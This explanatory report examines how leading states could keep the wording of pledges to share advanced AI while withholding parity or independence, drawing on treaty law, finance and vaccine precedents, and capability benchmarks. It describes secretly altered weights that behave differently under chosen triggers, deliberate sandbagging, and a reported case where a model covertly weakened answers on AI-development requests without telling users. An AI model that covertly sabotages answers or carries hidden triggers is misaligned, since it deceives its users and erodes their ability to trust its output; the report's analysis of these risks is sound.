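# Hollow Compliance with Promises to Share Advanced AI

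## Promises to share advanced AI with other states

A few states host the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence. Officials, researchers and AI companies have proposed bargains under which these states would share their AI with states that host no such companies. A leading state could openly break its promise, or it could practice hollow compliance, following its wording while deliberately withholding what the promise was meant to provide. For example, it might hand over a weaker system than the one it uses itself, or one that it can switch off or secretly steer.

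A sharing pledge is a promise, in a treaty, contract or declaration, to give other states AI systems or access to them. A leading state, whose companies or agencies hold the most capable AI, makes the pledge to a partner state, which does not control how the systems develop. As of January 2025, the leading states were chiefly the United States and China, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the subject from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to catch up.

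### What a recipient can do without the provider

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers. Developers set these numbers through training, in which specialised chips adjust them repeatedly until the model gives good answers. The finished numbers are the model weights, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the parameters that encode a system's core intelligence. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so a model can lose the label when someone builds a better one.

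A partner state that holds a model's weights and has enough chips can run the model inside its own borders, copy it, and train it further on its own data without asking permission. The developer cannot take the weights back. But the state still cannot produce the model's successor, because the weights do not come with the data, methods and computing power used to make them. Weights are also of little use to a state without chips. Dennis and colleagues make the more general point that a large gift of one AI resource may achieve little if the recipient lacks the others.

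Most people who use AI have hosted access, meaning that they use a model online while it runs on machines its provider controls, and never handle the weights themselves. They may use an app such as ChatGPT or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model and receive answers. Hosted access spares the recipient the cost of building data centres, and the provider can offer its newest model the day it is ready. However, the recipient cannot use the model without the provider. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen 2024), an essay on what the US government could offer other states, notes that a provider can cut off API access at any time.

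Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. A state with the chips to run these open weights can use them without a pledge. A pledge is therefore worth only what it adds to the models a partner can already download or rent. In early 2025, it might not have added much. OpenAI offered ChatGPT in all but seven United Nations member states at the time. Dennis and colleagues also listed redundancy among the problems with benefit sharing, since markets might spread AI widely without help.

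Leading states have reasons to prefer hosting a model to handing over its weights. A provider that runs the model itself can watch for misuse and refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) points out that anyone can remove the safeguards once weights are open, and a state that receives weights privately could do the same. Leading states are also reluctant to share weights because nobody can recall them, which is the same reason partners want them. The US government has treated the location of weights as a security matter. The Carnegie Endowment describes a US rule that covered both the sale of advanced chips and the storage of advanced weights abroad. The rule placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies, shut out arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia, and put most of the world in a middle category. The Trump administration was preparing to repeal it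 in May 2025.

### Why a leading state would promise to share

One motive is to increase prosperity abroad. Dennis and colleagues point out that about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access, and that in January 2025 a year's ChatGPT subscription, at 20 dollars a month, cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Left to the market, AI could mainly enrich countries that are already rich. Governments of poorer countries tend to want not only cheap subscriptions but also the ability to build, adapt and regulate the technology themselves.

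A leading state also has selfish reasons, since it can trade AI for diplomatic support. US restrictions on chip exports to China, for example, depend on the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which all hold parts of the supply chain. Washington could offer them a share in the resulting AI in return. China and the US have already made similar gestures towards poorer countries. China's Global AI Governance Initiative lists "shared benefits" among its principles, and a US partnership announced in 2024 pledged $100 million for training and wider access.

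The motive that matters most for hollow compliance is to persuade other states not to race. A government that expects the winner of an AI race to take everything has reason to run its own programme and cut corners on safety. With a promise to share, it would lose less if another state won. If the government believes the promise, it may gain more by scaling back its own programme and taking its share than by staying in an expensive race that it will probably lose. Dennis and colleagues state explicitly that this reasoning works if the commitments are credible. They also cite modelling work that suggests sharing the technology itself can encourage racing, because it narrows the gap between leader and laggard. A laggard that now sees a chance of winning may enter a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

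Dennis and colleagues distinguish sharing by what changes hands:

- **Resources for developing AI**, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. These help a recipient build systems of its own, and are what leading states guard most closely.
- **Access to finished systems**, through apps, APIs or published weights.
- **Money**, for instance a portion of AI companies' profits or of the taxes on them. The recipient can spend it on AI or on anything else.

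A partner would most naturally ask for access to a finished system in place of its own frontier programme. The partner could easily count any money it received, but access is much harder to appraise.

### Lead first, share later

Several proposals call for one state or coalition to lead in AI first and then share it with others. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) suggests that the United States and its democratic allies use their existing lead in chips and models to found an agreement with three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems, and keep dangerous capabilities away from non-members. Sharing would compensate members for the burden of regulation, and control over chips would let the founders enforce the agreement, because a state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

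O'Keefe took the name from "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower offered to spread the civilian uses of nuclear technology while containing its dangers. O'Keefe's list of things to share includes subsidised access to frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training for local experts, and cash. The essay mentions model weights only as a hazard. O'Keefe worries that a recipient might break the agreement and keep the weights and chips it had received. He wants a form of sharing that empowers recipients and is robust to their defection, but he leaves open how to design it. A partner would notice that the founders could later withdraw most of the AI on his list.

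Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a similar exchange in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". In the passage quoted in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a coalition of democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)" while offering the benefits of powerful AI (the carrot) to a growing group of countries. In exchange, those countries would support the coalition's strategy for promoting democracy. Amodei also compares this plan to Atoms for Peace. Anthropic's 2026 paper calls for a lead over China of 12 to 24 months by 2028 and argues that this lead would make the United States and its allies more attractive partners, which would in turn strengthen the lead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a joint frontier project of the United States and its allies, with access to advanced chips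 as a key incentive to join.

Critics object to these plans on two grounds. The physicist Max Tegmark opposes the race itself. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to US national security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, focus more on the recipients, arguing that "sharing" can amount to dependence. They point to global health, where countries that supplied genetic material for research have usually failed to obtain the resulting products, such as those developed for pandemics. The precedent is suggestive, though those countries had less to bargain with than a state that could build frontier AI on its own. Some later proposals try to address this concern by pairing safeguards with support for recipients' independence. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*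 (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities while transferring technology and redistributing economic gains.

A leading state may also promise sincerely to share advanced AI and later have strong reasons to regret it. While the race is undecided, it needs its partners' chips, votes and restraint, and promising to share is an easy way to get them. If it then wins decisively, it needs its partners less, and sharing becomes riskier because the systems are more powerful and could help a rival catch up. Other states also become less able to punish it for breaking the promise. Justen suggests that very advanced AI might let the leading state abandon nearly any commitment with few consequences, and adds that the mere belief in this prospect, true or not, could stop other states from agreeing to deals they would otherwise want.

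### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Justen separates benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which shifts that balance substantially towards the recipient. Monitored access to an American model is a benefit, while frontier model weights, offensive military technology and a veto over how the leader develops or deploys its systems are forms of power. Justen rightly calls the boundary fuzzy, since enough money, given irrevocably, also becomes power. The distinction matters here because a state that closes its own frontier programme gives up power, and Justen thinks that benefits alone may not be enough compensation. His example is China, which might fear that the United States would take the concession, keep full control of the technology and give China little in return. A leader can comply hollowly by promising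 something that sounds like power and delivering only a benefit.

### Pledges in 2026

Pledges so far have been vaguer than the proposals. On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration in favour of advanced AI that is "widely available to all". Ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also signed. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists neither the United States nor China, the two states with the most to share, among the signers. The phrase "widely available to all" does not specify which systems, from whom or on what terms.

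The closest a leading state has come to a sharing pledge was at the June 2026 summit of the G7, the group of large wealthy democracies. Days earlier, President Trump had ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* cites diplomats who told Reuters that the leaders were discussing access for "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies. The scheme was still under discussion when the summit closed, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). In early July, the US government was still deciding which allies could use the models most capable of cyberattack and defence, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*.

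In 2024, Justen doubted whether the US government would ever be in a position to share AI that private companies own. The government has since shown that it can at least influence who gets access. Besides its order to Anthropic, it asked American developers not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, before release. It has since reversed that request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). But blocking a company's exports is easier than making it hand over its weights, and a pledge to share weights would need the company's consent or a law to compel it.

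### The example of states A and B

In a hypothetical case, State A's companies have the most capable AI in the world. State B is some way behind, but it has good researchers, a large stock of chips and its own frontier programme. The two states sign a treaty under which A promises B "access to its most advanced AI systems" and B gives up its frontier programme.

B's compliance is easy to see. It stops its large training runs, its best researchers leave for other work or other countries, and its chips go to other uses or become outdated. If the treaty collapsed in the first year, B could restart within months. After five years, it would be starting almost from nothing against a leader that had kept developing AI. Dennis and colleagues warn that any recipient state that plans around shared AI and then loses it may end up more dependent than if nobody had promised it anything.

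A's side is harder to pin down. It might deliver any of the following.

- **Equal weights.** A hands over a copy of the same model that its own agencies use, at the time they begin using it. With enough chips B can run the model for as long as it likes, whatever A later decides.
- **Older weights.** A hands over a model that it has already replaced. B controls the model completely, but A's own ministries, laboratories and armed forces work with something better. A can say that this is the most advanced system it has cleared for export.
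- **Hosted access.** B's officials send their requests to data centres in A. The model may be exactly as good as A's own, and B has it until A decides otherwise.
- **Secretly altered weights.** A hands over what looks like the equal model, after training it to behave differently in circumstances that A has chosen. It might, for instance, give B's negotiators slightly worse advice whenever the other party is A.

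A could argue that each of these deliveries honours the treaty because it gives B access to an advanced system. But only the equal weights would replace what B gave up. When the file arrives, B's engineers could not tell whether the copy had been altered just by looking at its billions of numbers.

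## Hollow compliance: keeping the words of a pledge and defeating its purpose

Suppose that state A gives state B the weights of a model that A's own agencies stopped using a year ago. This is hollow compliance only if four conditions hold:

1. A has promised B AI systems or access to them.
2. A's conduct fits the wording of the promise, on a reading that A can defend.
3. B does not get what the promise was for.
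4. A intends this result, or knows about it and accepts it.

### What each condition excludes

If A had promised nothing, it would be free to export an old model, as any country is. B might think this ungenerous, but B would not have closed its frontier programme.

A would be in open breach if its conduct did not fit the wording, for example if it refused B any access. B would be just as badly off as under hollow compliance, but it could point to the sentence A had broken and restart its own programme without looking like the party that wrecked the treaty.

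A party can also break the words of a pledge while serving its purpose. *Creative Non-compliance* (2021), a study of Britain's Covid-19 lockdown, describes people who broke the rules and justified it by saying they had kept to their spirit. A would be in a similar position if it missed the treaty's delivery date by two months because it was repairing a security flaw in B's copy.

The purpose of a pledge is often open to dispute. Suppose B gave up the chance to build systems that were as good as A's and that no other state controlled. A's delivery makes up for both losses only if it provides parity, meaning B's system is as capable as the one A uses itself, and independence, meaning A can neither switch B's system off nor secretly steer it. Older weights give B independence but not parity. Hosted access may provide parity, but A could still shut the system off or steer it. Many pledges have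 more modest purposes, though. If A had only promised cheap AI tutors for B's schools, a slightly old model on A's servers might do everything B wanted.

Hollow compliance is intentional, which separates it from an honest failure to deliver. An honest failure is a real possibility here, since A's government does not own the models it has promised. *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards?* (Walter 2004) examines East Asian governments that pledged to adopt international financial standards after the crisis of 1997–98. It identifies four points at which such a pledge can fail, and A's could fail at any of them. The legislature might never pass a law that compels companies to hand over their weights. The government might have the law and choose not to enforce it. The office that licenses exports might lack the staff or skill to do its job. Or the companies might quietly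 supply something worse than the law requires.

B would receive the same weak model in all four cases. Walter notes that outsiders often struggle to tell deliberate laxity from incapacity, and that a government has an interest in claiming that the failure was beyond its control. It may even underfund an agency so that it fails. The definition therefore includes knowing acceptance as well as intent. A government that learned its licensing office was sending B outdated models, and did nothing about it, could not plead incompetence. B's best evidence of whether A knowingly accepts the failure might be what A does after B complains.

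### Creative compliance and mock compliance

Tax lawyers have long used literal obedience to a law to undermine the policy behind it. McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, calls this creative compliance. People who practise it treat the law as material to work on, looking for gaps and exemptions they can use and rigid definitions they can avoid.

One of her examples is the "orphan subsidiary" of the 1980s. British law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' profits and debts in its accounts. A firm counted as a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half of its equity or controlled the composition of its board. A parent that wanted to hide risky borrowing could therefore set up a firm with two classes of shares, keep one class, and let its bank hold the other. The parent and the bank each owned half of the firm and appointed half of its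 directors, so the firm did not legally count as a subsidiary. But the parent's directors had two votes for every one that the bank's directors had, so the parent controlled the firm while keeping the firm's debts out of its own accounts.

Parliament replaced these tests in 1989 with a broader one based on actual control. Companies responded by forming fifty-fifty joint ventures and claiming that neither partner had actual control, which kept the debts out of both partners' accounts. McBarnet found other weaknesses in broad principles. Companies asked for guidance on how regulators would apply them, then treated it as a new set of rules to work around. Regulators also feared losing in court. Britain's accounting enforcement panel could override literal compliance that gave a misleading picture, but it never did so in its first ten years. A state that wants to deliver less than it promised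 could exploit either kind of drafting, by working around precise terms or by disputing what vague ones mean.

McBarnet also stresses that creative compliance is only a claim to have complied. Nobody knows whether the claim is valid until a court rules on it, and it often succeeds because nobody contests it. A tax dispute can at least go to court, but A and B may have no court that both accept, so A's reading of the treaty could stand indefinitely.

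Walter argues that governments are most likely to adopt a standard on paper and ignore it in practice when real compliance is expensive and outsiders find it hard to check. Publishing economic data to the standard of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) was cheap, and anyone could look up on the IMF's website which countries had done so. By the end of 2003, eight of the ten major East Asian economies met that standard, but none had fully adopted international accounting standards, which were costly for firms and hard to monitor.

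The figures on bank capital are better evidence of pretence than that comparison, which mainly shows reluctance. In a World Bank survey, 90% of countries reported adopting the international minimum, which requires banks to hold capital worth 8% of their risk-weighted assets. In early 2002 Indonesia's main banks officially averaged 19.3%, compared with 12.4% for American banks. A year later the rating agency Moody's graded the financial strength of Indonesian banks at E and that of American banks at B. Capital ratios and strength ratings measure different things, but a gap this wide is reason to doubt the official figures. Walter's later book, *Governing Finance*, describes the outcome in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand as varying degrees of "mock" compliance.

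Both of Walter's risk factors apply to a pledge to share frontier AI. A could lose its lead by handing over equal weights, and B would have trouble checking what it had received. A is also under less pressure than the governments Walter studied, which had promised reform to lenders and investors whose money they needed. A is the stronger party, and it needs B less as B's programme decays.

### The duty to perform a treaty in good faith

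International law gives B an argument against a purely literal reading. Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a treaty in force binds its parties and "must be performed by them in good faith". Some members of the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafted the convention, wanted to add to the article that a party must not act to frustrate a treaty's object and purpose. According to the commentary in the Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), the majority left this out because they thought good faith already implied it.

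The International Court of Justice applied the article in 1997 to a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over a 1977 treaty to build dams on the Danube. It held that the treaty's purpose and the parties' intentions should prevail over literal application. B's lawyers would cite this judgment and could also cite Article 27, which bars a state from using its internal law as an excuse for not performing a treaty. A could not excuse itself by saying that its constitution protects the property of AI companies.

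A's lawyers could point out that the court limited its statement to "this case" and had observed that both sides treated the treaty's explicit terms as negotiable in practice. In its commentary, the Commission also presumes that a treaty's text expresses what the parties intended, and warns against reading into it what it does not contain. A could therefore argue that if B wanted the same model that A's agencies use, B should have put that in writing.

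Salmon (2011), in *1969 Vienna Convention*, explains that the duty is also limited by the text of Article 26, which covers only valid treaties in force. He favours a wider principle that would also bind states to informal agreements if they meant to be legally bound. Even under that principle, a declaration that merely favours making AI "widely available to all" would probably not create a duty that a partner could enforce.

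### Seven ways to read one phrase

In its treaty with B, A promises "access to its most advanced AI systems". Justen's essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists choices a state makes when it shares AI, and A could make each of them in a way that fits this wording.

| Choice | What A could deliver | How A could defend it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow or general model | A system that only does medical research or plans supply chains | It is the most advanced system of its kind |
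| Generation | A model one to three generations behind A's best | It is the most advanced system that A has cleared for export |
| Output limits | A general model that refuses to discuss whole subjects | B has access to the system, and nobody promised it every answer |
| Monitoring | Hosted access, with A's staff reading B's requests | The treaty does not mention privacy |
| Revocability | An account that A can close | The treaty sets no minimum period |
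| Speed | The newest model, running slowly or in only a few copies at once | The treaty sets no minimum amount |
| Disclosure | A model without any account of how A trained it or how it compares with A's others | The treaty covers systems and leaves out documents |

Justen presents these choices as legitimate ways for a leading state to share benefits while keeping its technological edge and stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading. He points out that if leading states close off their frontier development, a model from an earlier generation could still be better than anything on the open market. He also lists sharing computing power, data or expertise, though A would find it harder to describe any of these as an AI system.

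Whether a limit is legitimate depends largely on when A declares it and why. If A announces before B signs that it will withhold help with designing pathogens, and gives its reasons, the limit is part of the bargain. B can ask for something in return, or keep a small programme of its own. If A announces in the fifth year that B will only receive old models, B can no longer do either. A can defeat the purpose of the treaty even if it is completely open about the change, so secrecy is not one of the four conditions.

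Disclosure differs from the other choices because it affects whether B can notice them. If A does not say how the shared model relates to its own, B may mistake an older generation for the newest. A could also combine several small reductions, such as sharing a slightly older model and running it slightly slower, none of which would look like a broken promise on its own.

### Scoring a vague promise

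The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House show how difficult it is to measure compliance with loosely worded pledges. In 2023 leading companies agreed to eight commitments on safety, security and public trust, and by mid-2024, 16 companies had signed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the companies had kept them. The commitments contained no criteria for deciding this, so the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

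The 16 companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Eleven scored zero on the commitment to protect model weights from theft. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company might guard its weights well without disclosing it, so the scores cannot show hollow compliance by any company.

The wording of the commitments left a lot open. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question and disagreed in about a quarter of the 480 cases, largely because the commitments were ambiguous. Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, but half of them made no models that generate either and so met the commitment without doing anything. All 16 earned a point for joining a forum for sharing information because they belonged to the same government-backed consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic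 earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. The first version of the commitments also applied only to models more powerful than any released at the time, so a company could have signed it without taking on any duty for the products it was already selling.

A partner state would face the same problem with higher stakes. If A and B never agree on what counts as "most advanced", neither can prove whether A has kept its pledge.

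### Three hard cases

**Vaccines close to expiry.** In June 2021 the G7 countries promised to share 870 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine with poorer countries. In November COVAX, the global scheme for distributing vaccines, and the African Union's vaccine-buying and public health agencies jointly complained that most donations had come with little notice and short shelf lives. They asked that doses arrive with at least ten weeks left before expiry. The following month Nigeria destroyed more than a million expired doses.

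Donors had pledged a number of doses, so a vial with three weeks left counted as much as a fresh one. The pledge was meant to get people vaccinated, and the doses that were destroyed failed to do that. It is less clear whether donors intended this. They had mostly kept spare doses for their own populations and released them late, which was selfish but different from planning to send something useless. After the joint complaint, they could no longer say they did not know about the problem. A donor that kept sending nearly expired doses after that, when it had fresher ones and the recipient had not agreed to take the old ones, would meet all four conditions.

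**Nuclear technology.** Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states renounced nuclear weapons. In Article IV, the parties promised to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and the main exporting countries then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines, published in 1978, call for restraint in selling technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. Many developing countries have objected ever since that this denies them what Article IV promised. The suppliers emphasise the word "possible" and note that the same article ties peaceful use to the treaty's ban on spreading weapons.

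The suppliers have the better case on the main point. They published their limits, and the safety concern is real, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. But they set the limits after many states had joined the treaty and given up the option of building nuclear weapons. In 2008 the group also allowed its members to sell civilian nuclear technology to India, which has never joined the treaty. Countries that had accepted the treaty's restrictions could reasonably ask what they had gained. The Article IV case is therefore best seen as a declared safety limit that a supplier could also use as cover for refusing a sale on commercial or political grounds.

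**A filter against cyberattacks.** Suppose A gives B its newest model with a filter that blocks help with hacking, while A's own intelligence agencies use it unfiltered. A can argue that B's copy might leak to criminals, and that A's other ministries and private companies have the same filter. B can answer that its cyber defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, because they have to find the holes in their own networks before someone else does. If B had kept its programme, its defenders would have had an unfiltered model too.

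If A described the filter before B signed, B accepted a model without full parity and has little ground for complaint. If A added it later, A's reason for adding it and the way A applies it still matter. A could show good faith by letting vetted defenders in B use the unfiltered model on the same terms as A's own agencies. If A refuses, knowing that this leaves B's networks more exposed, its compliance is hollow for cyber defence, even if B's model is as good as A's own for everything else.

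## Weaker models: degraded quality, open and concealed

The easiest way for state A to keep its lead while appearing to honour the treaty is to give state B a degraded model, one that A has made or kept weaker than the model it uses itself. A can do this in four ways, some of which B would notice much sooner than others.

### Four ways to deliver less

A can wait to send B each model until A's own agencies have replaced it. This takes no technical work, and A can easily justify the delay because it gives A's testers more time to find dangerous flaws. B will normally know it has an older generation, because models have names and release dates. But if A keeps its newest model secret, B cannot tell how far behind it is.

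A can also remove particular abilities. It can leave material on a subject out of the training data, so that the model never becomes good at it, or it can train the model fully and then add safeguards that block certain requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the company's two top models as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. A state that held the weights could strip out safeguards, but to restore an ability the model never learned, it would have to find the missing material and train the model further. Safeguards are also easier to notice, because a blocked request usually produces a refusal, while a missing skill just produces a worse answer.

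If A hosts the model, it can give B less computing power. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they generally do better on hard problems when they can write more of it, so A can weaken B's model by cutting the reasoning short. A can also run the model slowly. Customers will pay extra for speed. Anthropic charges double for a mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises a variant that is two to three times as fast as the standard one. If A's agencies had the fast mode and B's did not, a software project that took A's AI ten hours could take B's 25.

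B could time A's responses, but it might have to take A's word for why they were slow. Leicht, who writes about AI strategy for countries outside the United States and China, warns that exporters may divert scarce computing power to their own training runs or domestic customers. They can also fake a shortage that no contract covers.

Finally, A can assure B that it has the full model but deliver something weaker. It could put the newest model's name on an older one, send some of B's requests to a smaller model, or train the model to do badly on chosen subjects. Researchers call deliberate underperformance of this kind sandbagging. B can at least plan around a weakness that A discloses, but if A hides it, B might believe that a first-rate model has checked its power grid for security holes when a weaker one did.

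### Whether a good model is good enough

A somewhat weaker model could still be extremely useful, so how much B loses depends on whether it needs AI as good as everyone else's. Leicht argues that countries often do, for economic, administrative and security reasons.

His economic argument is that firms with inferior AI will lose business to rivals with better systems, because AI will make competition faster and more international. He points to high-frequency trading, where firms build expensive infrastructure to gain microseconds. That is an extreme case, since one trader's gain is largely another's loss. A hospital in B would not lose its patients to hospitals in A that had better diagnostic software. The argument is more convincing for industries where B's firms compete directly with A's, such as software or drug development.

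The administrative argument is that companies and citizens can use AI to produce regulatory filings, legal challenges and synthetic media faster than officials can deal with them. A government without comparable AI could fall behind the people and companies it is supposed to regulate. In B's case, the best equipped might be A's companies, which could prepare their filings in B with a model that B's regulators could not get.

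Leicht's security argument is the strongest. Criminals and hostile states will have AI close to the best available, because they can steal models, bypass their safeguards, or download open weights. More capable models help both attackers and defenders, so a country with weaker AI than its attackers is at a disadvantage, however good its AI is in absolute terms. B therefore needs a model for defence that is at least as good as the best one its attackers can get. If B regards A as a possible adversary, it needs a model as good as A's. Leicht acknowledges that all three arguments are uncertain and that not every use will need the best AI.

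Plenty of evidence supports the opposing view that a model somewhat behind the best provides most of the civilian value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's next model down, for most everyday purposes. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) describes Chinese open models as already the basis of academic research and industrial use of AI in many countries, and Leicht puts open models about a generation behind the frontier. A translation tool or a maths tutor also doesn't get worse when someone else gets a better one.

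But Mowshowitz recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, the tasks a government would most want a frontier programme for. He also compares two current models from one company, and B might be waiting much longer than the time that separates them.

### What an 18-month delay costs

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models that reason at length before answering.

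If progress is steady, the gap between A and B is the yearly rate of progress multiplied by the delay in years. At 14 points a year, an 18-month delay leaves B 21 points behind, slightly more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Actual gaps would vary around this figure, because companies release models at irregular intervals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, scored 162.5. The best model at least 18 months old on that date was OpenAI's o1-mini, at 136.6, so B would have been 26 points behind. Eight days later, B would have become entitled to o1, which scored 142.7, and the gap would have shrunk to 20 points.

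The same delay sets B back further when progress is faster. Models that did not reason at length improved by only about 6 points a year, so at that pace an 18-month delay would set B back 9 points. The last column below is for progress at double its present rate.

| Delay | Gap at 6 points a year | Gap at 14 points a year | Gap at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| 12 months | 6 | 14 | 28 |
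| 18 months | 9 | 21 | 42 |

Suppose progress suddenly jumps from 6 points a year to 14. A's own models start improving at the new rate immediately, but for the next 18 months B still receives models from the slow period. Over that time the gap grows by 8 points a year, from 9 to 21, even though A could truthfully tell B that its export policy had not changed.

A long delay can leave B with a worse model than it could download for free. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that scored 157.3. Epoch AI's trend line for the best models had reached that level in early February, about five months earlier. A partner given an 18-month-old model that July would have received o1, which scored nearly 15 points below K3. At that point, a promise to share models more than about five months old was worth little for general use. B could not count on this alternative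 forever, though. Leicht doubts that companies will keep giving away their most capable models, since they have to earn money from them.

The index is a rough guide to usefulness. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index. B may lose little by being 21 points behind on work that neither A's model nor B's can do well enough.

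A general score can also hide a large weakness in one area. Kimi K3 was only about 5 points behind Fable 5 on the index. But when British and American government institutes tested its ability to attack software, it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. B might therefore accept a model because of its overall score and find out later that it was poor at the one thing B needed.

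### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing hacking data

Moonshot deliberately weakened K3's successor in this same area. Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, is K3 with much more training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice environments in which the model learned by trial and error, but kept the general coding material. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

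*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, so the cuts doubled the failure rate. The older K3 had solved only 33.3%, which means the cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement the new model would have made. They also put the released version below a rival open model from DeepSeek, which scored 85.7%. This fits Moonshot's explanation that it did not want to push open models further in hacking.

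Much of the hacking skill probably survived because attackers and ordinary programmers need many of the same abilities. On a test of AI coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, less than a point below Claude Opus 5.5. If A wanted to deny B all help with hacking, removing the obvious data would not be enough. A might also have to damage the model's programming ability, which B would soon notice.

A smaller cut would be much easier to hide. Anyone who compared K3.1 Pro only with K3 would see that the score had more than doubled and would have no reason to suspect that Moonshot had held anything back. The public knows about the cut because Moonshot announced it and published the uncut version's score. B would likewise depend on A to disclose a cut, since only A could run both versions.

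Moonshot had made no pledge to a partner state, so its conduct was not hollow compliance. But governments may soon require exporters to make similar cuts. The week before the announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software vulnerabilities.

### Limits that users cannot see

The closest documented case of a concealed reduction is Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In the model's system card, a document describing its tests and safeguards, Anthropic disclosed that the model would identify requests "targeting frontier LLM development" and limit its effectiveness on them without notifying the user (Willison, 2026). (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.) Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.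 Willison, a software developer, objected to a model that "silently corrupts" its answers about designing AI chips to slow down other people's research.

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", and that the company backed down the day after the release. Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguards visible while keeping them in place. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to remove the restriction.

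Anthropic had published the policy and had not lied about the model, but a user who received a poor answer could not tell whether the policy was the reason. The critics reacted within a day because they could read about the limits in the system card. Working them out from the model's answers would have been much harder. At a rate of 0.03%, a sample of a thousand ordinary requests would most likely contain none that the limits affected. An AI laboratory would have encountered them far more often, but it could easily have attributed a bad answer to the difficulty of the question. A state that wanted to slow B's research could adopt the same limits and leave them out of the documentation.

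Accidental faults give some idea of how long users take to notice an unannounced problem. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with software that chose between a quick model and a slower one that reasons at length. The software broke for part of the first day, and the answers were noticeably worse. Users complained at once, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the fault the next day.

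A subtler problem at Anthropic lasted for weeks. From 5 August 2025 its systems sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server, which made some answers worse. The fault affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after an unrelated change at the end of the month. In mid-September Anthropic published an explanation of this and two other bugs from the same period. It admitted that its own tests had missed what users were reporting.

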